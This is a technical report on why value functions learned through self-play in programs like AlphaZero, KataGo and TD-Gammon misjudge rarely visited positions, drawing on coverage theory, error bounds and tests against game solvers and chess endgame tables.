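# Blind spots in learned value functions in self-play training

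## How self-play trains a value function

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against current or past copies of itself. It needs no human games or teacher, and it has produced superhuman programs in chess, shogi and Go. The program learns, among other things, a value function, which estimates how the game will turn out from any position. The estimates can be good for positions that come up in self-play but badly wrong in other regions, called blind spots, including some that an outside opponent can bring about on purpose.

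The games are mostly two-player and zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. One number therefore describes the result for both: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Chess, checkers and Go also involve no chance or hidden information. Every position in such a game has a true value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly from there. A computer can calculate the true value of every tic-tac-toe position in moments, but chess and Go are far too large for that, so a program has to estimate the values.

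A program also needs a policy, a rule or network that gives each possible move a probability. Most strong programs add tree search, which looks ahead from the current position before choosing a move. Developers usually save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training.

### One training cycle

The standard recipe is that of AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described a single neural network that takes a position s and returns two things at once:

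(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, p is a list of move probabilities (the policy output), and v is a number estimating the final result z from that position. The weights start out random, and the early play is more or less random too.

On each turn the program runs a tree search. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) describe this search in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. Each pass walks down from the current position, preferring moves with a high value so far, a high probability in p and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds that position, takes the network's v for it, and averages v into the value of every move along the path. After the last pass, the program counts how often the search visited each available move. If three moves received 70, 20 and 10 of 100 visits, the search's move probabilities,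 written π, are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at the ordinary setting. Early in the game the program draws its move at random from π for variety; later it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into p at the root of each search.

The same network and the same search choose the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the rules supply z. The program then stores every position of that game together with its π and the one z, and training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

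l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value output. If the network gave a position v = 0.6 and the side to move lost, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, and training pushes v down. The second term is smallest when p matches π, so in the example above it pulls the policy output towards 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The last term penalizes large weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

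The network then plays the next games with its new weights, and the cycle repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new network took over the self-play games only if it beat the best earlier one by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and continually updated a single network. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the networks.

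This loop should improve the program because the search concentrates its visits on moves that lead to high values. That normally makes π a stronger policy than p, and training p on π passes the improvement on to the network. Training v on the resulting games then updates the value function to reflect the stronger play. According to Trudeau and Bowling, however, the search improves the policy only as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. The search uses v to choose the moves, and those moves produce the data that correct v. The data also correct v less than their volume suggests, because a whole game yields only one independent result, however many positions it contains, whereas every position has its own π.

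### Two meanings of "accurate"

Suppose many training games pass through one position. The v that minimises the squared error is then the average of their results. With 70 wins and 30 losses for the side to move, the best v is 0.4. But those are the program's own wins and losses. Accordingly, Trudeau and Bowling define v as an estimate of the expected outcome under AlphaZero's current policy. (In practice the training data also include games from slightly older versions, so v lags a little behind.)

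Someone who wants to analyse a position, or to field the program against a strong stranger, usually wants the true value. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, give the equation for it. For a game whose only reward is the final result it comes down to

V*(s) = max over moves a of −V*(s_a)

where s_a is the position after move a, and finished games take their value from the rules. Values count from the side of the player to move, hence the minus sign: what is good for the opponent in s_a is bad for the player who moved there. One can solve the equation backwards from finished games, and no policy appears in it anywhere. What this program, or any other, tends to play makes no difference to V*.

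The expected self-play result and the true value of a position are equal if the program plays perfectly for both sides from there onwards. Otherwise they can be opposites. Suppose it is White's turn in an invented position. White has a quiet move that loses, and a sacrifice that wins only if White follows it with one exact move. A thousand training games reach this position. In 990 of them, White plays the quiet move and loses. In the other ten, random noise leads White to try the sacrifice, but White misses the follow-up and loses. Black has won all thousand games, so the network settles on +1 for Black. This matches the self-play results exactly, so the squared error is zero and the value term of the loss does nothing to change the estimate. But the true value for Black is −1, so the estimate has the largest possible error.

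Search may not help here. It can find the sacrifice only if it evaluates the position after the exact follow-up as good for White. Unless it reads to the end of the game, that evaluation comes from the same network, which has trained on no games from that position and on many games that Black won from similar-looking ones. The sacrifice therefore looks poor and gets few visits. Worse, when the program plays Black against an outside opponent, it will steer towards the position that allows the sacrifice, because it rates that position as won.

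Boige and colleagues use a different training target from AlphaZero's. They train on the right-hand side of the equation for the true value, with the network's current estimates filled in for V*. This target assumes White makes the best available reply, whether or not White played it in the game, so it is closer to the definition of the true value. It still depends on the network's estimate of the next position, and the program computes it only for positions that occur in the training games.

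### Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon

Concern about what a program can learn by playing itself is about as old as self-play. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program for the IBM 704 that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of board features, such as the balance of pieces and control of the centre. It learned the weights through play. After several unsuccessful attempts to have one program learn while playing both sides, Samuel split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost often enough (usually three times), the program made a drastic change by setting Alpha's leading weight to zero.

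Samuel needed the drastic change because the learning could get stuck on what he called secondary maxima, which are sets of weights that are better than all their near neighbours but not the best. When Beta is at such a maximum, any small change to Alpha makes Alpha play worse, and the matches between them don't show that better weights exist. Over a first series of 28 games, the program still improved from extremely poor play to being described as "a better-than-average player", but it had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

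Samuel also found that bad play by the opponent often misled his program, a problem closely related to the gap between predicted result and true value. The program corrected its scoring by comparing the score of a position with the score a little later in the game. It treated a rise as evidence that it had rated the earlier position too low. But the score also rises when the opponent blunders, and then the earlier rating may have been fine. Samuel made the program's corrections smaller after rises than after falls, which limits the damage but does not distinguish a blunder from a rating that was too low.

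Samuel later moved away from self-play. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he wrote that the earlier methods had improved the play despite an "absence of absolute standards", and he turned to about 250,000 positions from recorded master games, whose moves could serve as a standard. But in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he recalled that even players below master strength found the later program's limitations and led it into lines where it did very badly. That version had learned largely from books, so the episode is not evidence against self-play in particular, but it shows that people were looking for such lines early on and did not have to be experts to find them.

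The first great success of self-play came in backgammon. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained a neural network to estimate the probability of winning from each position, and used it to play both sides, choosing whichever move led to the best estimate. Temporal difference learning moves each prediction towards the next one in the same game, and the last prediction towards the actual result. A parameter, λ, controls how far back in the game a correction reaches. At λ = 1, the method amounts to training every position on the final result, as AlphaZero does. After 200,000 games, the best network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial-grade program, compared with 59.4% for a network of the same design trained on a human expert's choices. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the program lost a 40-game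 session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

Tesauro warned as early as 1992 that a system learning to predict and to choose moves at the same time might get stuck in a state that was "self-consistent but non-optimal". He also pointed out that a network trained on its own play has to perform against other players, whose styles lead to different positions. In 1995 he wrote that in a game without dice, self-play might explore only a very narrow part of the possible positions and arrive at "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results" within that part. Backgammon has some protection because the dice push games into positions that neither side chose. For other games, he suggested adding variety from outside, such as random starting positions or some randomness in the choice of moves. AlphaZero's noise and randomly drawn early moves are examples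 of the second approach.

### What counts as a blind spot

In this report, a blind spot is a set of positions that self-play rarely or never reaches and on which the program's estimate is badly wrong in a way an opponent can exploit.

A blind spot differs from an ordinary weakness because it involves positions that rarely occur in training. The 1992 backgammon network played the late racing phase poorly, but backgammon games routinely end in that phase, so a shortage of examples can hardly be the reason. Tesauro attributed the weakness to the way the network represented the board. Such a weakness hurts the program in game after game, including games against itself, so the results in its training data reflect it. In the invented position with the sacrifice, the thousand results contain no trace of the error.

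The condition that an opponent can exploit the error matters because an inaccurate estimate does not always lead to a wrong move. Tesauro gives an example with two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but picks the right move. TD-Gammon resembled the second network. Its estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, but the errors were similar for every candidate move, so they largely cancelled when it compared moves.

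Search can also keep a wrong estimate from doing harm. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where they could check every legal position. With search, the program learned to play optimally. Its value output still rated some won positions as lost, a few with great confidence, and the errors were largest on positions rarely or never visited in training. Those positions meet two parts of the definition, but an opponent gains nothing from them in a game this small.

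## Why self-play data leave some positions misjudged

A network can badly misjudge positions that self-play rarely reaches, because those positions contribute little to its training loss. A program that keeps playing often runs into its own mistakes and learns from them, but this depends on which moves it tries, and in self-play the same network guides the moves of both sides.

### The loss as a weighted average

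Let d(s) be the share of the training data that position s makes up. Averaged over all the data, the value term of AlphaZero's loss is

L(θ) = Σ_s d(s) · [(v_θ(s) − m(s))² + Var(s)]

Here v_θ(s) is the network's estimate, m(s) is the average result of the training games that passed through s, and Var(s) is the variance of those results. Training cannot change the variance; it can only move v_θ(s) towards m(s), and d(s) is the weight given to each position. A position with d(s) = 0 drops out of the sum, so the network's estimate for it depends entirely on how the network generalises from other positions.

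Positions that are rare in the training data can also stay misjudged. Suppose a position makes up one millionth of the data and its estimate is off by 2, the largest possible error. It adds 0.000004 to the loss. A change to the weights that lowers the squared error by 0.0001 on a tenth of all positions reduces the loss by more than twice as much as correcting the rare position would, so training will favour that change even if the rare position stays as wrong as before. A big enough network could in principle fit both, but the rare position may not stay in the data long enough. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that the main training run of KataGo, an open-source Go program that refines AlphaZero's method, produced 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games. The network trained only on a moving window of recent samples, which grew to about 22 million. An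 unusual but instructive game therefore left the training data after a while, whether or not the network had learned from it.

Training evenly on all positions would not obviously fix the problem. Boige and colleagues point out that a narrow selection of positions may miss strategically important ones, while a broad, uninformed selection may waste most of the training on irrelevant ones. Self-play concentrates on positions that matter in games between players like the current program, which is sensible unless the program later faces a different kind of player.

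The 120th problem of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, involves highly unusual shapes. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post by KataGo's developer, the Go programs of 2019 almost completely failed at it. The developer suspected that insufficient exploration was partly to blame. After a further week of self-play, with about 70% of games starting from positions in the problem, KataGo handled it well. This was a single informal run, but it suggests that the network had enough capacity to learn the problem and that ordinary self-play games had not taught it.

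### Overrated and underrated moves

Because the program's estimates influence which moves it plays, self-play corrects overrated moves more readily than underrated ones. When the program overrates a move, it plays the move often, the results fall short of its estimate, and training lowers the estimate. But it rarely plays a move it underrates, so it gets few results that could raise the estimate.

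Researchers who study human learning call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that it arises even if the learner never gives up on an option completely. In the paper's example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after the ten further trials, whereas a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one. Over all possible first results, the learner's expected final average is −0.141, although each payoff is an unbiased sample. The bias fades as the number of trials grows, so a program could correct it by continuing to try every move often enough.

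AlphaZero-style programs try unlikely moves mainly because of the random noise in the search, and the noise may not get a good move very far. Wu noticed in informal tests that such a move could look bad at its first evaluation, which prevented further search and left the move undiscovered. The search rule makes it easy to see how. At each step KataGo picks the move with the highest

V + 1.1 · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

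where V is the move's average value so far, P its probability after noise, N its number of visits, and N_total the visits to all moves together. Take an invented case with 600 visits in total. The favourite has V = 0.3, P = 0.9 and almost all the visits, which gives a score of about 0.34. A rival with P = 0.05 has had one visit, and the network rated the position there at −0.5. Its score is −0.5 + 0.67 = 0.17, so it doesn't get a second visit. If the rival was in fact the winning move, the search has just recorded evidence against it.

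KataGo counters this by giving every root move that has received any visits a minimum of √(2 · P · N_total), or about eight in the example. Eight visits help if the move's merit shows up a few moves later, but they do little if the network also misjudges the later positions. KataGo also switches the noise off on the roughly three quarters of turns where it searches only briefly. Trudeau and Bowling see a similar limitation in AlphaZero, which draws early moves at random and so leaves later positions less explored. They vary the starting positions for this reason.

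A program that overrates a move can correct the estimate by playing the move and learning from the result. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this "corrective feedback" in *DisCor*. It works well in a problem with a single move and an immediate reward, because the learner observes the true value of whatever it chose. It can fail when a learner trains on its own estimates of later positions. Their example is a tree of seven positions with rewards only at the ends. The learner visits the end positions least, so their errors last longest, and every update copies those errors to the positions above. Visiting the upper positions more often does not help while those errors remain. For one family of such problems, the number of training rounds needed can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree, even when the data include every possible step.

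Boige and colleagues train on targets of this kind, yet they saw no instability in any of their games. They hypothesize that errors may partly cancel because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier. AlphaZero trains on final results, which avoids the problem of copied estimates. But when the network overrates an attack for White, those results correct the error only if Black finds the defence, which the same network typically underrates. As in the earlier example of the sacrifice, the wrong estimate then survives on a position that self-play visits all the time, while the positions after the defence remain rare.

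### A refutation that appears once in a million games

In a toy game, player A can take an immediate draw or enter a risky line. In the risky line, player B wins by finding three exact moves, however A replies, and A wins if B misses any of them. With perfect play B finds all three, so the risky line is worth −1 to A, and A should take the draw.

Suppose that B makes each exact move 1% of the time when the chance comes up in self-play. The full refutation then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

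| Position | Times reached per million risky games | Average self-play result for A | True value for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A's risky choice | 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | −1 |
| After B's first exact move | 10,000 | 0.9998 | −1 |
| After B's second exact move | 100 | 0.98 | −1 |
| After B's third exact move | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A network that fits these results rates A's risky choice at 0.999998. Its mean squared error on that position is about 0.000004, all of it from the variance of the results. A network that returned the true value, −1, would have a mean squared error of almost 4, about a million times larger. Training on these games would therefore replace even an initially correct estimate with the wrong one.

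If A had entered the risky line in every one of the 4.2 million games in KataGo's main run, the run would have contained about four full refutations. If the line had come up in one game in a thousand, the chance of even one refutation would have been about 0.4%. An outside opponent who knows the three moves can play them whenever A enters the risky line, which A will do at every opportunity.

The assumption that the 1% stays fixed is doubtful. With 4.2 million risky games, B reaches the position after the second exact move about 420 times. If the third exact move ends the game immediately, the search scores it as a win under the rules as soon as it visits that move. Training then makes the move more likely. The value function starts to rate the position before it as lost for A, so the search begins to favor B's second exact move too, and the error is corrected from the last move backwards.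 Self-play presumably removes many errors in this way.

If B still needs thirty accurate moves to convert the advantage, however, the search has to rely on the network's own estimates, as it did with the sacrifice, and the exact moves get few visits. Since the policy output trains on visit counts, the probability of those moves may even fall below 1%. The toy game therefore models refutations whose benefit is too deep for the search to reach and is not something the network has learned to recognise.

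*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that traps, positions in which a wrong move gives the opponent a fairly simple winning strategy, are abundant even in grandmaster chess. Earlier studies, reviewed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), argued that UCT, an older relative of AlphaZero's search, tends to misjudge traps. Those searches did not have AlphaZero's trained networks, so the findings don't tell us how often self-play leaves a trap undiscovered.

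### What a fixed set of games can establish

Theorists have studied how much a fixed set of recorded games must contain for a learner to work out the right strategy without playing any more. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by switching strategies alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the true value against any opponent.

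For a single decision-maker, the data are sufficient if they cover the best strategy, meaning that they include the situations and choices it leads to. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that covering the equilibrium is not enough in a two-player game. Their proof uses two small games in which both players choose at the same time and player A receives the amount in the table from player B.

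| | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A plays a2 | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is (a1, b1). A's payoff would drop from 0.25 to 0 if A switched to a2, and B's loss would rise to 0.5 if B switched to b2. In game 2 the equilibrium is (a2, b2). Suppose the data contain any number of rounds of (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b2), but none of (a2, b1). The data then cover the equilibrium of both games but are identical for both. In game 2, always playing a1 guarantees A half a point less than the 0.75 that a2 guarantees. In game 1, always playing a2 guarantees A a quarter of a point less than a1 does. Whatever pair of strategies a learner proposes, including mixed ones, the players' possible gains from switching add up to 0.25 or more in at least one of the two games.

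The missing cell matters in both games because it shows what happens when one player departs from the equilibrium and the other does not. Cui and Du's condition, unilateral coverage, requires the data to include every such departure by either side. A somewhat larger game, which Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, use as an example, makes the pattern visible:

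| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (a1, b1). To confirm it, one needs the rest of the top row, which shows that B cannot do better by switching alone, and the rest of the left column, which shows the same for A. The other four cells are irrelevant because both players would have to switch at once to reach them.

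Cui and Du showed that unilateral coverage is sufficient and that no weaker condition works for every game. They also extended the negative result to games in which the players take turns. In the toy game, unilateral coverage requires records of games in which A enters the risky line and B refutes it. A self-play run can contain millions of games in which A enters the risky line but none in which B refutes it. Records of perfect play would also lack these games, because two perfect players would take the draw every time. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves that in some zero-sum games, even unlimited records of equilibrium play do not allow a learner to recover an equilibrium unless it can also interact with the game.

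Later work has relaxed the condition. The amount of data needed depends on how often a departure from the equilibrium leads to a situation, divided by how often that situation occurs in the data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) caps the numerator of this ratio, so frequent situations no longer need a proportionally large share of the data. The data must still include every cell of the cross.

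Zhang and colleagues' method gives each departure the highest value consistent with the data, and it needs good coverage only of the departure that looks best by this measure. Suppose the equilibrium cell of the last table makes up 90% of the data and each of the other four cells in the cross makes up 0.1%. Under the older analysis, estimating the equilibrium to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10 million samples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The new analysis requires only about 11,000, because the payoffs in the four rare cells are so clearly worse that a few samples from each are enough to rule them out.

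This helps with departures that are rare in the data, but much less with ones that are absent. Without other knowledge, an unseen cell could be worth anything, so the highest value the data allow for it is the maximum possible, which makes it the departure that needs coverage. In the worst case the new condition is the same as Cui and Du's, and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) still assumes unilateral coverage. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) also notes that checking the condition is circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are good enough to find it. The equilibrium in Go is unknown, so the condition can't be checked there.

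### How far this carries over to self-play

Self-play keeps generating new games, so Cui and Du's impossibility result for fixed datasets does not apply to it directly. If every legal move keeps some minimum probability, an endless run will eventually fill in every missing cell. But any actual run ends, and at each point the network has only the results so far. If those results fit two different games, they alone cannot show which one is being played. The toy game suggests how long the decisive result can take to appear.

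Unlike Cui and Du's learner, a Go program knows the rules, so it could in principle calculate the missing cell by looking far enough ahead, but it doesn't have the computing time. A network may also generalise correctly to a refutation it has never seen, which a learner that treats every cell separately cannot do. For both reasons, self-play's prospects are better than the theorem alone would suggest.

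However, the learners in these theorems typically keep track of what they have not seen. Cui and Du's algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers its estimate of each player's payoff wherever data are scarce. In the toy game, a pessimistic A would take the draw because the records don't rule out a refutation. AlphaZero's value output has no such safeguard. It is a single number that doesn't indicate how many games support it.

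Stronger play can also remove evidence from the training data. Suppose B does learn the refutation and A switches to the draw. The risky line then disappears from new games, and with a moving window its refutations eventually disappear from the training data too. Training then no longer corrects the estimate, which can drift as the network changes to fit other positions. If it drifts far enough upwards, A will try the risky line again, which would bring back the evidence if B still plays the three refuting moves.

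### Error bounds from dynamic programming

Older theoretical work addresses how much harm errors in the value function can do. Approximate dynamic programming methods repeatedly apply the equation for the true value, using approximate values in it. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) gives error bounds for these methods in terms of the largest error on any position. These bounds are hard to use because training controls an average error, and the largest error may be on a position that is missing from the data.

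Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, derived bounds that use average errors instead. In one simple case, after many rounds and with no mistakes in choosing the best move for given values, their result becomes

shortfall ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ)² · C · ε

The shortfall is how far a player's average result falls below the true value when the opponent plays a best response, the strategy that does best against that player. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The error ε is the average error in fitting the values during the worst round of training, with positions weighted by their share of the training data. C measures how much more common positions can be in play than in the training data. It compares a position's probability after a given number of moves with its share of the training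 data, and takes the largest ratio that any position and any pair of strategies for the two players can produce. C is a weighted average of these largest ratios over all numbers of moves.

The factor C undoes the averaging in the loss. If a position makes up one millionth of the data and its value is off by 2, it adds only 0.000002 to ε. But an opponent who can force that position makes it a million times more common than in training, and multiplying by a million restores the full error of 2. If a strategy can reach a position that is absent from the data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

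C covers all strategies of both players, so it demands more than Cui and Du's cross. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021), which uses the same definition, notes that requiring such coefficients to be small restricts how the game itself can behave. Chance can help keep them small, because dice limit how reliably the players can steer towards a particular position. In a game without chance, the two players together can be certain of reaching any position that can arise in legal play, so the ratio for that position is one divided by its share of the data. Boige and colleagues put the number of positions in Connect Four at about 10¹², so even training data spread uniformly over them would give ratios of about that size.

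The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for such games. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 19,800, so even without any mismatch, an average error of 0.001 would allow a shortfall of almost 20, when the worst possible shortfall is 2. The theorem also fits AlphaZero only loosely. In Perolat and colleagues' method, each evaluation step assumes that the opponent replies as well as possible for a set number of moves, according to the current values, whereas AlphaZero records what its own copy happened to play. AlphaZero's error after A's risky choice is therefore large by the theorem's measure.

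## Value errors measured against perfect play

The error bounds from approximate dynamic programming depend heavily on positions missing from the training data. In a solved game, researchers can check the value function on those positions directly against an oracle, which is a solver or precomputed table that gives the true value. They have done this for several small games and for the parts of chess and Go that oracles cover.

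### Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

AlphaZero learned to play tic-tac-toe optimally, but its value output was least accurate on positions it had rarely or never visited in training. Grupen and colleagues trained it for 500,000 games, or about 90 for each of the 5,478 positions that can arise. They calculated the squared error of its value output on each legal position. Values run from −1 to +1, so the largest possible squared error is 4.

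Two groups of squared errors stood out, one above 1 and one above 3.5. If the true value is a win (+1), a squared error above 1 means the network's estimate is below 0, on the losing side, and one above 3.5 means it is below −0.87. In many positions the policy output picked a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function allows this because it has separate terms for the policy and the value, and no term that compares them.

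To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the value output into a second policy. They evaluated the position after each legal move and gave move a the probability

π_v(a) = e^{v(a)} / Σ_b e^{v(b)}

where v(a) is the network's value for the position after move a, here taken from the side of the player choosing the move. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the search's move probabilities π and π_v:

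D = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a) / π_v(a))

Suppose that one of four moves wins, the other three lose, and the search puts all its probability on the winner. If the value output has the four results exactly backwards, D is 3.14. If it has them right, D is still 0.34, because values between −1 and +1 can't make π_v put any more probability on the winner. Now suppose that all four moves win and the search puts all its probability on one of them. If the value output correctly rates them equal, D is 1.39, although nothing is wrong. D therefore detects real contradictions, but it also rises whenever the search settles on one of several equally good moves.

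Grupen and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaZero whose games began from random legal positions, so that it saw the whole game many times. Its values had almost no large errors, yet by this measure its policy and values disagreed more than those of ordinary AlphaZero. The researchers correctly conclude that accuracy and agreement are different properties, but ties between good moves could produce the same pattern.

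The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. With value-informed selection (VIS), the program chooses some of its training moves from π_v instead of from the search. If the value output overrates a position that the search avoids, the program now sometimes goes there, and the result can correct the estimate. Value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA) relies on the symmetries of tic-tac-toe: rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning, while swapping the two players' pieces reverses it. For each training position, VISA finds the variant whose estimate differs most from the original's and adds it to the training data with the appropriate result.

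In tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS had a squared error above 3 on 0.6% of positions, compared with about 4% for AlphaZero. The average error on the measure of generalisation was 1.44 for AlphaZero and 0.64 for VISA-VIS. A network that always output 0 would have an error of 1 on won or lost positions and 0 on draws, so its average error would be lower than AlphaZero's in this test.

Checking every position was no longer practical in 4×4 tic-tac-toe or Connect Four, so Grupen and colleagues searched for positions with bad value estimates. They had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, running its search as usual but then making the move with the lowest probability. From these games they collected every endgame position where the value estimate had a squared error above 1, which gave 10,241 positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. Three separately trained networks all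 misjudged the 4×4 positions, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

On these positions, VISA-VIS reduced the average squared error from 2.63 to 1.20 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. The divergence fell from 1.41 to 0.33 in tic-tac-toe and from 0.98 to 0.43 in Connect Four. The comparison favours VISA-VIS because the list includes only positions that AlphaZero misjudged, and nobody ran the same search for positions that VISA-VIS misjudges. Even with that advantage, its errors are still larger than those of a network that always outputs 0.

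It is also unclear how many of these positions are blind spots in the sense used here. Both players had to choose the worst-looking move turn after turn to reach them. An outside opponent controls only one side, and the program would normally play well on the other.

### Value error, regret and error rate

A wrong value matters only if it leads to a wrong move, and a wrong move does not always lose the game. Boige and colleagues therefore measured three things separately.

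Value error is the average of |V*(s) − v(s)| over a fixed set of test positions, where V*(s) is the true value of position s and v(s) is the network's estimate.

Regret is the average loss in true value from the agent's choice of move. If the agent moves from s to s_a, the loss is V*(s) − (−V*(s_a)). As before, V*(s_a) is negated because the opponent moves next. The loss is 0 for a best move, 1 for a move that turns a win into a draw, and 2 for one that turns a win into a loss. An agent whose estimates are all too high by the same large amount has a large value error but no regret, because it still ranks its moves correctly.

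To measure error rate, the agent plays complete games against a perfect opponent from a fixed list of openings. The error rate is the fraction of games in which the agent gets a worse result than the opening's true value. This is a stricter test than regret because mistakes accumulate over a game. An agent that spoils a won position on 1% of its moves has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 moves.

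The solver also affects how strict the test is. For Connect Four, Boige and colleagues used one that computes the distance to the end of the game and delays a loss for as long as possible. Their solver for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board, determines only who wins and plays arbitrary moves when it is losing. Because Hex has no draws, the agent can only make a mistake when it is winning and the solver is losing. The solver therefore plays arbitrary moves until the agent's first mistake, so a low error rate in Hex is weaker evidence than the same rate in Connect Four.

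### One-step value learning

Boige and colleagues used these measures to compare AlphaZero with a much simpler method, approximate value iteration. Its training target for a position is the value of the best available move, according to the network's current estimates. The network outputs only a value, and there is no tree search. During training, the program looks one move ahead, then plays the best-looking move 70% of the time and a random one 30%.

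So many random moves would work badly in AlphaZero, because its target is the final result of the game. A random blunder late in the game changes the target of every position before it. In one-step learning, the target doesn't depend on the move the program plays next, so the program can reach unusual positions without teaching the network that the positions before them were bad.

One-step learning and AlphaZero used the same network design, apart from AlphaZero's additional policy output, and the same amount of training data and number of updates. Boige and colleagues trained AlphaZero with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 search passes per move. In both Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, more search made AlphaZero's values more accurate, but one-step learning had a lower value error than AlphaZero at every search budget, and the gap grew during training. To check that their AlphaZero was not unusually weak,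 they compared it with an independently written Connect Four program, which performed similarly.

Part of AlphaZero's measured error arises because it learned to predict the results of its own games, in which it picked moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them. More search makes play stronger and brings the results closer to the true values, which is consistent with the improvement at larger search budgets. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the extra random moves, which gave one-step learning different positions to train on.

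Better values did not always mean better play. The one-step program, which chose its moves by looking one move ahead, had regret and an error rate close to those of the strongest AlphaZero versions in Connect Four. With a win counting as +1 and a loss as −1, it averaged −0.09 per game against AlphaZero with 512 passes, so it lost slightly more than it won. In Hex it had lower regret and a lower error rate than AlphaZero at any budget, and it averaged +0.38, equivalent to winning 69% of the games. It evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with AlphaZero's 512.

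AlphaZero's search seems to compensate for much of the error in its values. To test this, Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's search and policy output but replaced its values with those from one-step learning. The error rate against the solver fell at every search budget in both games. They also removed the policy and looked several moves ahead using each set of values. Looking further ahead improved play with both sets, but play with the one-step values was still clearly better.

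One-step learning also had lower value error than AlphaZero in artificial games that Boige and colleagues generated as trees of moves with known values. These games have no board, so a network cannot recognise a new position by its resemblance to old ones. One-step learning's moves were only slightly better in deep, narrow trees, where search could compensate for AlphaZero's inaccurate values.

Othello and 9×9 Go are too large for these exact tests, so the one-step program was instead compared with MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program that ran 200 search passes per move. When it looked only one move ahead, the one-step program was weaker than MiniZero. But MiniZero played better in both games when its search used the one-step values. This shows that the values are useful in larger games, but it doesn't show how close they are to the true values. Boige and colleagues acknowledge that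 random exploration could miss rare strategies, so a lower average error does not rule out blind spots.

### Chess endgames

Chess is unsolved, but endgame tables list the true value of every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) uses these tables to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. In nine endgames with three or four pieces, the program chose one move in every position where the choice could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. This test counts wrong moves, so it is closer to measuring regret than value error.

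Haque (2021), in a longer thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, added a sample of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The rates for the strong network, which had learned by self-play, were as follows:

| Search passes per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (one endgame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
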